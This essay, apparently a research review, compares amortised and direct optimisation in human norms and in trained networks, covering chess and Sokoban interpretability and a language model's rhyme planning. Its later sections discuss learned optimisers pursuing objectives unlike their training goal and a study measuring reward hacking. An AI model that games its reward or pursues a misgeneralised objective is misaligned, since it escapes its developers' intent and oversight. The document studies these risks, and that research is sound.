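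Leibo and colleagues define a norm by how people respond to behaviour. An action is normative if a community has a conventional pattern of approving of it, or of disapproving of the alternative, and this pattern extends to strangers. This fills a gap in the formula for deontic value, which treats rain as a cue to use an umbrella in the same way as it treats a red light as a cue to stop, even though nobody disapproves of a person for getting wet.

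Pattern completion looks like amortised optimisation, because past learning supplies the answer without a search. But people have also heard others weigh up options, so a brain that completes patterns could deliberate by producing a similar argument one step at a time. Evidence that people sometimes think about consequences before obeying a norm would therefore not refute the pattern-completion theory, which makes it hard to test against other accounts. Leibo and colleagues judge the theory by its usefulness and do not claim that it describes how humans really are.

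### Rules as stored decisions

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls describes a view of rules that is very close to amortisation. On this *summary view*, people decide cases one by one, according to the consequences of each decision. When they notice that cases of a certain kind keep getting the same answer, they record it as a rule so that they can decide the next such case faster. Because the rule only summarises what has usually been best, anyone may reconsider whether to follow it in a particular case.

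R. M. Hare developed a similar idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *intuitive level*, people follow simple principles, such as not lying. At the *critical level*, they work out which principles to have and what to do when these conflict. Hare imagines an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no biases, and so could work out the best action in every case without principles. Human beings do need principles, and Hare thinks they should choose the ones that do most good when ordinary people adopt them, judged over the situations they are likely to meet. This is the amortised problem from the first section, with a principle in place of the adjustable function. A situation that almost never occurs hardly changes the average, which explains why Hare gives little weight to far-fetched counterexamples.

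Hare also argues that people would have reason to keep to principles even if thinking took no effort, because they judge badly under stress or when they have something to gain. Suppose that lying would be best in ten of 1,000 conversations, and that someone who considers each case judges it correctly 90% of the time. She tells nine of the ten justified lies and 99 of the 990 unjustified ones. She would do better never to lie unless a justified lie does more than 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. Under the arbitration rule of Daw, Niv and Dayan, an agent likewise uses a stored value when searching would add too much noise.

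In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman propose that the ideal answer to a moral question is what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain about it. People can't bargain over every encounter, so they approximate that agreement with methods that take less effort, including rules, estimates of everyone's welfare, and imagined negotiations.

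Suppose someone at the back of an eight-person queue only wants a napkin. Waiting would take her ten minutes, while going to the front would delay each of the others by five seconds. Under the rule, she should wait. But anyone in the queue might want a napkin another day, so they would probably all agree to an exception that saves one person ten minutes and delays the other seven by a total of 35 seconds. If she has time to imagine this agreement, she can work out the exception without being taught it. On this account, she should do the extra thinking when the likely improvement on the rule outweighs the time and effort involved, which is the same trade-off that Keramati and colleagues proposed for habits.

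Some stored answers did not come from anyone's reasoning. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Boiling it removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the traditional process, which takes days of scraping, grating, washing and waiting, also prevents harm that would take years to appear. A cook who only boiled the root would notice no difference and might teach the shortcut to her friends. Henrich argues that such methods spread because people copied those who did well, without knowing which part of their behaviour had helped.

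If this is right, much inherited wisdom is amortised selection. Many generations tried variations, the more successful variations survived, and each new cook learns the result without the reasons. This is a limited argument for respecting traditions that nobody can explain. A practice can also spread because it is easy to copy or because powerful people enforce it, and a cook who does not know why she washes manioc for so long will not know when she can safely stop. Someone who worked out a rule herself may at least remember its purpose.

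### Rules that make an action possible

Rawls thought the summary view was wrong about many rules. On his *practice view*, some rules define an activity, and the actions within it do not exist without them. A man can swing a piece of wood at a ball anywhere, but he can strike out only in baseball. Rawls suggests that if a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best for everybody on this occasion, people would take it as a joke.

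A practice rule is hard to see as an amortised policy. Amortised optimisation stores a function that picks good actions, so the possible actions and their scores, J(a; x), must already exist. The three-strikes rule cannot be a stored answer to how many strikes a particular batter should have, because that choice does not arise within the game and could not have arisen before the game existed. Hare's archangel could forget every summary rule and work out each case afresh, but would still need the three-strikes rule to play baseball.

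An agent that plays a game keeps the rules in its world model, which determines what it can do and what happens as a result. It can then plan within those rules or play from habit. A game's designers can also optimise the game itself, for example by asking whether three strikes make for better baseball than four. Rawls accepts this kind of reasoning about a practice as a whole, but distinguishes it from reasoning about a single action within the practice.

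He treated promising as a practice too. Suppose a woman wants to borrow a ladder. Using it for a day is worth 10 to her, keeping it would be worth another 4, and the owner would be worse off by 3 if she kept it. If everyone knows that she decides each case by adding up everyone's gains and losses, the owner can predict that she will keep the ladder, since 4 is more than 3. He will not lend it, and she misses out on the 10. She would do better as someone who keeps promises regardless of such calculations. Thinking takes no effort in this example, so the rule benefits her by making her predictable rather than by saving computation.

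This argument does not apply to every norm. People could hit each other before there was any rule against it, so the rule against hitting can still be a stored decision or an aversion. Traffic lights are a mixed case because crossing a road does not depend on any rule, but having right of way does.

### Planning inside the rules

A rule can also restrict a planner without replacing it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents assume that others share a set of norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own interests. A newcomer infers the norms from behaviour that self-interest would not explain.

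Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a rule forbids picking apples from a nearly bare tree. If the rule exists, a hungry agent leaves the apples alone 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 20%. Each time the first agent sees a hungry agent leave the apples alone, it should multiply its odds that the rule exists by 4.5.

| What the newcomer has seen | Probability that the rule exists |
|---|---|
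| Nothing | 0.05 |
| One hungry agent leaves the apples | 0.19 |
| Two | 0.52 |
| Four | 0.96 |
| Four, then one that picks them | 0.73 |

Once the newcomer is fairly sure of the rule, it complies, and its behaviour becomes evidence for the next newcomer. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that groups of such agents could agree on norms even if they began with different beliefs, and could sustain institutions such as limits on harvesting and payment for work that benefits everyone. The same process could presumably sustain a pointless rule. If the first few agents happened not to like apples, a newcomer that assumes shared norms might infer a prohibition, obey it, and teach it to others by example.

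These agents store beliefs about rules and compute their plans afresh, which makes them more flexible than agents that have stored an action. If a second orchard opens, an agent that is avoiding the bare tree can go there at once. It may also find loopholes, such as shaking the tree if the rule forbids only picking. A rule can also reduce planning effort by removing options. The cyclist with three ways to go at each of ten junctions has 3^10, or 59,049, routes to compare, but if a rule forbids one way at every junction, only 2^10, or 1,024, remain.

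A planner that treats the rule as absolute will wait at the red light even in an emergency, but one that treats breaking it as only a disadvantage will cross when enough is at stake. The disadvantage can come from the agent's own motivation to comply or from what it expects others to do. This is again ordinary planning, and the simulations show that it can support a system of norms, but they don't show that people's norms work this way.

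### Is cooperation the quick response?

If people store norms as ready-made responses, they should follow them more when they have less time to think. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak seemed to have found this in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In their game, four people each receive a sum of money, say 40 cents, and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each person ends up with 80 cents, but someone who keeps her 40 cents while the other three contribute theirs ends up with a dollar. A planner who cares only about money contributes nothing.

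People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues explained this with the *social heuristics hypothesis*. They proposed that people store cooperation as a default because it usually benefits them in daily life, where people meet again and remember. They then cooperate in the laboratory too, where it does not benefit them, unless they have time to notice the difference. In this report's terms, they are using a stored policy outside the situations that shaped it.

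In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of their money people contributed under time pressure than after a delay.

| People included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The two rows differ so much because 65.9% of the people under time pressure took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the delay group answered too early. Excluding the slow responders can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 62% of their money, the rest decide slowly and contribute 50%, and time pressure changes nothing, so both groups average 54%. If the researchers drop the slow people from the time-pressure group, its average rises to 62%, while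 the delay group stays at about 54% because nearly everyone in it can comply by waiting. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with this kind of selection and no causal effect.

Rand replied that an experiment in which two-thirds of people ignore the time limit hardly tests time pressure. This objection has some merit, because if answering quickly raised contributions by ten points, but only for those who did so, comparing all participants would show a difference of 10 × (0.341 − 0.075), or 2.7 points, which is easy to miss. But even if the experiment did not test the hypothesis, that does not make the ten-point difference among compliant participants any more trustworthy. Everett and colleagues (2017) changed the procedure so that people kept to the time limits, and still found that deliberation reduced cooperation.

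Reviews of the wider literature disagree. Rand's 2016 analysis of 67 studies found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, in games where players could not gain by cooperating. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) examined 82 experiments and found a weaker effect, with no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. A theory of norms should therefore not depend on the claim that time pressure makes people cooperate.

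Even if time pressure reliably makes people cooperate more, the effect might not be about norms. Morris and Cushman point out that a proper test would also vary whether a norm is present, and would have to show that time pressure matters only when one is. One experiment by Cone and Rand came close by presenting the game as a competition. People still cooperated more under time pressure, which might suggest that haste makes them kinder rather than more obedient. But they contributed only about one cent less, out of 40, than people who saw the game as cooperative, so the experimenters had probably not given them a competitive norm. Morris and Cushman also note that time pressure makes people more likely to retaliate against bad treatment, which is hard to explain as kindness.

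### Observations that would separate the accounts

A better test is to change one thing a norm might depend on, such as its purpose. Suppose a swimming pool forbids running because the tiles are slippery. The owner then lays rough tiles and tells everyone that running is now safe, but leaves the "no running" sign up. A swimmer who has always walked is late for her lesson.

| What she has stored | What she does |
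|---|---|
| A bad value for running | feels uneasy about running until she has done it a few times without harm |
| How swimmers behave here | walks while the others walk, and runs once they do |
| A past decision whose reason she knows | reconsiders the rule, and runs |
| A constraint on her plans | walks, but takes the shortest permitted route |

If she never knew why the rule existed, the news about the tiles gives her no reason to reconsider it, and she behaves like someone following a tradition. Other changes would distinguish the remaining cases. New behaviour by other swimmers should have the quickest effect on someone who does what people like her do. Removing the lifeguard should affect only a swimmer whose planning took punishment into account.

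People seem to consider the purposes of some rules. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about jumping queues in different settings, and the answers depended on the reason for jumping the queue and the effect on those waiting. This fits the view that rules are stored decisions better than the view that they are simple aversions. But people judging a described case have time to plan, and key-pressing experiments by Hardwick and colleagues showed that a stored response can remain hidden until people have to act fast. Testing this would require changing a rule's purpose and limiting the time to respond in the same study.

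*Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, by Calcott and Cushman, compares two models of how people respond to others' moral judgements. In the first, the judgements bias a person's present choice without changing her values, whereas in the second they change her values. If experimenters stopped telling people what others thought, their choices would return to normal under the first model, but the change would last under the second.

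These tests may support different accounts. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, argue against the assumption that a single system or process makes people adhere to social norms. A person could avoid hitting people because of a learned aversion, copy others when deciding how close to stand, and plan within the rules of baseball. An experiment on queues may therefore reveal little about how she follows those other norms.

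## Can a trained neural network plan inside a stored policy?

A trained neural network is a stored policy, like the cyclist's memorised turns, but it computes an action from a situation through many layers of arithmetic, and some of that arithmetic could amount to a search. In a postscript to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge suggests that, for some problems, the best way for a network to give correct answers may be to solve each case directly, so training a policy could produce a planner inside it.

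### What counts as a learned optimiser

The usual definition of an *optimiser* comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A *learned optimiser* is a trained system that does this. The paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below", because the training algorithm above it is also an optimiser.

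Good results alone do not make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the only optimiser involved was the person who designed it. A learned optimiser may also pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. Training could teach it to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and both searches would earn the same reward until the agent encountered a door of another colour.

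Under this definition, a planner both looks ahead and compares alternatives, two abilities that experiments often detect separately. An agent *looks ahead* if its present choice depends on a representation of later actions or their results. It *compares alternatives* if it scores several options against an objective and picks the best. A cyclist who pictures her usual route all the way home is looking ahead without comparing anything. If she instead ranks three exits by their stored values, she is comparing alternatives but not picturing what follows.

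### Is there room for a search?

A search program usually loops and branches, whereas a standard network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* therefore suggests that a powerful learned optimiser would be hard to fit inside a single pass, although Millidge is uncertain and thinks new architectures might change this. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. The idea that it must loop comes from programs that explore a tree, and networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions.

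This reply has some force because a network could plan backwards. Trying all 59,049 routes through the cyclist's ten junctions one by one takes a long loop, but working backwards from home takes only ten steps, because each step can update every junction at once. A network with a few layers for each step and a few units for each junction could find the best route in a single pass. Chess has far too many positions for this, so a chess network could examine only a small selection of possible continuations.

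Readers of the post also disagreed about whether a language model's behaviour shows that it searches. One thought that language models must do something close to search, since they imitate goal-directed people so well. Another answered that a network trained on so much text could have learned heuristics that produce the same behaviour. Researchers have to look inside the network to settle this.

### Chess without a search program

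Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much of a chess program's search a network can store. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, at 50 milliseconds per estimate. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained *transformers*, the type of network used in current language models, to predict the estimates. To choose a move, their program has the network score every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score.

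| Player | Search program used during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorised positions cannot explain the transformer's success. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, with a little help from Stockfish. In an overwhelmingly won position, many moves score close to 100%, and the transformer could keep switching between different ways of winning and end up not winning. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above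 99%.

The transformer's tournament rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish version it had copied. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 91% against it. Much of this difference is presumably an amortisation gap, which a larger network might narrow.

In this program, ordinary code outside the network compares the alternatives. The results do not show whether the network looks ahead when it scores a move. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of some smaller networks while keeping the number of weights fixed, because a deeper network has room for more successive steps of calculation. Accuracy on puzzles was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Depth helps up to a point, but it would also help a network that only recognises complicated patterns.

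### Looking ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The full engine combines this network with explicit search, as AlphaGo Zero does, but the researchers used the network alone. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of *activations*, or internal numbers, for each of the 64 squares, so they could check where on the board it stores information.

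The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since these seemed likely to require looking ahead. The paper counts each side's turn as one move (chess players would call it a half-move), so the third move of a solution is the player's second turn.

The main technique was *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of this effect.

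Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. They also trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads information out of activations. It identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

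The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in positions selected to make this likely. The researchers followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, and did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. The amount of look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

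### When the network finds a move and does not play it

A network can compute the right move and still output the wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output step to its intermediate layers, which shows what move the network would output if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final layer did not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these positions and found the same signs of looking ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

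The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%. The later layers seem to store a preference for cautious play. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The changed network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

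The preference is useful in ordinary play, and the final layer raises the network's tournament rating from 1,670 to 2,268. The training objective would not have rewarded the wrong moves, because the search that supplies Leela's training targets gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits when the researchers ran it on these positions. The positions had probably never come up in training, so the network applied a preference that works in common positions to rare ones where it fails. A stored tendency can thus override a computed answer within one forward pass, much as a strong habit can outweigh a better action when habit acts as a prior.

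Another result makes it doubtful that the network chooses moves by a full search. Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. When the researchers ran it on the positions after the correct move and the chosen move, it rated the correct move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. If the network had compared the two moves this way, it would nearly always have picked the correct one.

### Plans in Sokoban

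In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a planning program or a separate world model. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and carries its internal state forward to the next step. It therefore has the recurrence that Millidge thought standard networks lacked.

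Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained a probe to read out, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changed after reaching an obstacle. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes it represented came closer to those it later followed.

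The researchers then altered these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short path or a long one, and added activations that marked the short path as one the agent would never use and pointed the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. In levels where a box had a short and a long route, the method sent the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases.

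This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them comes mostly from individual examples in which a route changes after running into a problem. The agent might be filling in a single plan with heuristics, without comparing it with others.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made this distinction explicit by reserving the word "search" for agents that compare several plans. Using a similar network, they predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%, and helped most in levels with long solutions. The agent also gave itself thinking time by walking in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled.

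But the researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions an ordinary search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

### A case for a learned optimiser

A later paper with some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It traced how the Sokoban network uses its weights to build plans. The network stores these plans in *path channels*, grids of numbers that each correspond to a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

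A plan develops as follows:

1. The network marks possible first steps next to the boxes and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. Its weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, so a route grows by a few squares at a time. A weaker set of weights lets it turn corners.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
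4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The copying weights represent where each movement leads, so they amount to part of a world model. The researchers also tested the last step, using a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

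Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in this 2025 paper that agents can be learned optimisers. They regard the numbers in the path channels as a value function as well as a plan, because the numbers transmit positive and negative information along a route and determine which route the agent keeps. These values differ from the training reward because the reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, while the path channels do not represent a route's length. The agent usually prefers shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one.

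The network certainly looks ahead and selects among alternatives. It is more debatable whether it represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues require of a learned optimiser. A textbook planner scores and compares complete plans, whereas in this network partial routes compete square by square, and the first to become established tends to win. That seems close enough to call the network a simple learned optimiser. It is a favourable case, because the network has only 1.29 million weights, it is recurrent, and its internal grid matches the grid of the game.

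### A language model that chooses its rhyme early

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's interpretability team, 2025) includes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model produces one word or part of a word at a time, so it could write most of a line before selecting a rhyme. The researchers gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit", either of which would fit at the end.

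When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for an unrelated word, "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the line to lead up to it.

This is good evidence of looking ahead, and the two candidate words suggest that the model held alternatives. Search would also require the model to score those words against some objective, and the experiment did not isolate such a step. "Rabbit" may simply have been the stronger association. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also point out that such explanations hold only for the prompts researchers examined, whereas an analysis of the weights covers every input.

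### What a competent agent has to know

The Sokoban network learned how movement works without being given a world model. Jonathan Richens and colleagues gave a general reason to expect this in 2025, when they proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its world.

The theorem assumes that:

- the world has a finite number of situations, which the agent can observe fully;
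- each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each situation;
- the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, and has at least two actions;
- the agent accepts goals as inputs, and for every goal up to a certain length its chance of success is close to the best possible.

In the proof, an experimenter recovers the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose the cyclist's town has a ferry that is on time with a fixed but unknown probability. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet by betting either that the ferry will be on time in at most k of the next 100 crossings or that it will be on time in more than k. The agent's first action shows which bet it has made. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If its choice switches when k reaches 70, the ferry must be on time about 70% of the time.

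The experimenter can repeat this for every action in every situation to recover all the probabilities. Longer goals give better estimates, and using four times as many crossings roughly halves the error bound. The method fails if the agent can pursue only one-step goals, because such an agent can succeed without its choices revealing these probabilities.

The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses its model to search. Suppose an engineer ran a planner for every possible goal and situation and stored the resulting actions in a table. An agent that only looked up entries in this table would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could recover the ferry's probability from its answers. In a trained agent, the information may likewise have been used during training and never since.

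The theorem's conditions are also demanding. Real agents usually see only part of their situation, and a chess network has one fixed goal, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem gives us more reason to expect a learned world model in broadly capable agents, but researchers still have to examine each network to find out what it does with the model.

### Thinking in writing

A language model can also get around its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate results. Within one pass, a result from a late layer cannot return to an early one, but text the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, where every layer can use it. A model with 100 layers has 100 successive steps to produce an immediate answer. If it first writes 1,000 words, it can use up to about 100,000 steps, although each word carries only a little information back to the first layer.

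*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes a learned optimiser that runs within one forward pass from one that runs across many linked passes. Millidge suggests that giving a model a scratchpad makes the second kind easier, and describes step-by-step prompting as a basic form of planning. Developers now also train models to reason step by step. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which learned to notice and correct errors in its own reasoning.

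Written reasoning can contain a complete search. If a model lists three routes, estimates the time each would take and chooses the fastest, it has looked ahead and compared alternatives, even if no single forward pass did both. The text does not prove that the model reached its answer this way, since it could have chosen a route before writing anything. An experimenter can test this by changing one of the estimated times so that a different route is clearly fastest. If the model still chooses the original route, the written comparison probably did not determine its choice.

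Training can then store the results of this reasoning. Suppose a model has two ways to approach a type of problem, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 20%, and uses each equally often. Its success rate is 40%, and 75% of its correct solutions come from the better approach. If developers train it to imitate only its correct solutions, it will use the better approach 75% of the time and succeed in 50% of cases. A second round raises these figures to 90% and 56%. Sandmann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works in a similar way, by distilling successful reasoning back into the model.

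After this training, the model still works through each problem, but it has amortised the choice of approach. Developers can also train it to give the answer without the written steps. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues did this for multiplication by removing a few steps at a time during training. A small language model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, doing the computation inside the network instead of writing it out.

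One version of a model can need long written reasoning to reach an answer that the next version produces in a single pass. Developers can also transfer a planner's results into a stored policy unintentionally, by training on text that earlier models produced by reasoning.

### Telling a stored response from a computed one

Experimenters can test a network much as they test a rat, and they can also read and edit the network's internal state. The table shows what each test should reveal and how it could mislead.

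| Test | If the response is stored | If the agent computes it | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | The old behaviour continues | The behaviour changes at once | Training may have stored a response for each goal |
| Change the rules | The agent acts as if the old rules held | The agent uses the new rules | A search can have the old rules built into its weights |
| Allow more thinking time | Little or no improvement | Better answers, especially to hard problems | Computation other than search may also need time |
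| Edit a future step in the internal state | The present action stays the same | The present action changes to suit | The agent may look ahead along only one plan |

Changing the goal is the closest equivalent of outcome devaluation, but it requires a network that accepts goals. An agent that searches for red objects and cannot use instructions will fail if the experimenter tells it to find blue doors, even though it is still a planner with a fixed objective. A better test of such an agent is to move the red objects somewhere new and observe whether it finds an efficient route to them.

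Changing the rules raises a similar problem. Some of Leela's components follow how particular pieces move, and Jenner and colleagues found that blocking these components often damaged its choice of move. If knights moved differently, Leela would probably play badly, although it had been looking ahead. Changes that leave the basic rules intact are more informative. Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear in Sokoban, and found examples in which the agent revised its plan to suit the new layout. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used the same copying weights to solve a 40-by-40 level, although the network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They had to strengthen those weights by a factor of 1.4 to keep the longer routes stable.

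A recurrent network, or a language model that writes out its reasoning, can easily be given extra time to compute, but a single-pass network cannot use it. The Sokoban agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as clear internal plans appeared. This makes it more likely that the plans explain the benefit, although a general improvement in the network could have produced both.

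Interventions on internal states provide the strongest evidence, but most so far have altered the contents of a plan. To test whether a network compares plans, an experimenter would leave two plans unchanged and alter only how good one of them appears to the network. If the network does compare them, an agent in a Sokoban level with two routes should switch when its preferred route's score is lowered below the other's, and the reduction needed should depend on the original gap between the scores. This test requires finding where the network represents each score, which researchers have come close to doing in the Sokoban network but not in a large language model.

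## Does the difference matter for the safety of AI systems?

Knowing whether a network plans would help to make it safe if planners and stored policies go wrong in different ways. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that they do. Its argument combines four claims:

1. A direct optimiser can depart without limit from its past behaviour. Given more computation, it searches further and may find actions unlike any it has taken before, so its safety depends entirely on its objective.
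2. An amortised optimiser mostly stays close to the behaviour in its training data. Developers can therefore influence it through the data as well as the objective.
3. If the data contain little dangerous behaviour, the main risk is that the amortised optimiser generalises wrongly. More computation should make such errors rarer.
4. Amortised optimisers improve predictably with scale, so developers could work out in advance how they will behave even in unfamiliar situations.

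Suppose a cyclist's quickest way home is to carry the bicycle across a railway line, and the cyclist did this on one of 1,000 recorded rides. A planner that minimises travel time will cross the tracks every evening once its search is wide enough to find that route. A model that copies the record perfectly will cross one evening in 1,000. A poorly trained model might cross one evening in 100, so further training would make it safer. However, training on this record would not bring the rate below one in 1,000, and even the perfect copy has a 63% chance of crossing at least once in 1,000 evenings.

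Millidge concluded that amortised systems are probably much safer overall. They should be less prone to sudden jumps in ability, and developers might be able to give them a rough notion of human values. Millidge expected advanced AI to be mainly amortised, with some direct optimisation, but was highly uncertain about this.

In the comments, Millidge also qualifies the first claim. Planning far ahead is hard because small prediction errors grow quickly. If an agent predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, a 100-step plan goes as predicted only 13% of the time. The quality of a planner's world model therefore limits it as much as its computing power does. Practical planners deal with this by replanning after every step, but replanning also helps a planner with a bad objective recover from its mistakes.

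### What the data can guarantee

One reader replied that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A planner's choices form a distribution too, and a network that modelled them perfectly would be just as dangerous as the planner. Another reader answered that the description still rules something out, since a model of today's text cannot supply knowledge nobody has. Both points seem right. The safety Millidge describes comes from a particular kind of data, such as a record of ordinary human behaviour, and amortisation alone does not provide it.

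Developers often use a planner to produce a policy's training data, as in expert iteration. If the planner finds the route across the railway tracks, a policy trained on its results will learn to cross the tracks without searching. One reader suspected that removing such solutions from the data would be as hard as keeping the planner from finding them.

One advantage of training data is that developers can inspect them before anyone uses the policy, whereas a planner may not produce a bad plan until it acts. This advantage shrinks if the system keeps learning after its release. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while a continual learner, such as a person, also keeps changing what it is disposed to pursue.

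### Predicting behaviour from scale

A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Such curves usually describe average performance on familiar kinds of data. A reader asked why the curves should predict mistakes in unfamiliar situations, since nobody can list all the situations a system might meet. Average performance can also improve while a model develops a serious failure. If a kind of situation makes up one case in 1,000, a model could go from always handling it correctly to always getting it wrong while its overall error fell from 5% to 4%.

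Even during training, performance in reinforcement learning does not always follow a simple curve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws that accurately predicted the results of runs with 10 to 100 times more computation. But in Craftax, a survival game, the best achievable performance did not follow a single law throughout training, and the paper argues that no such law exists for arbitrary environments.

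Larger models can still be safer on average. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking became less common as models grew and as the researchers improved the reward. The rate was still 11.9% with the largest model (32 billion parameters) and the best reward. These results support Millidge's expectation that scale helps, but they don't guarantee safety in any particular case.

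### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

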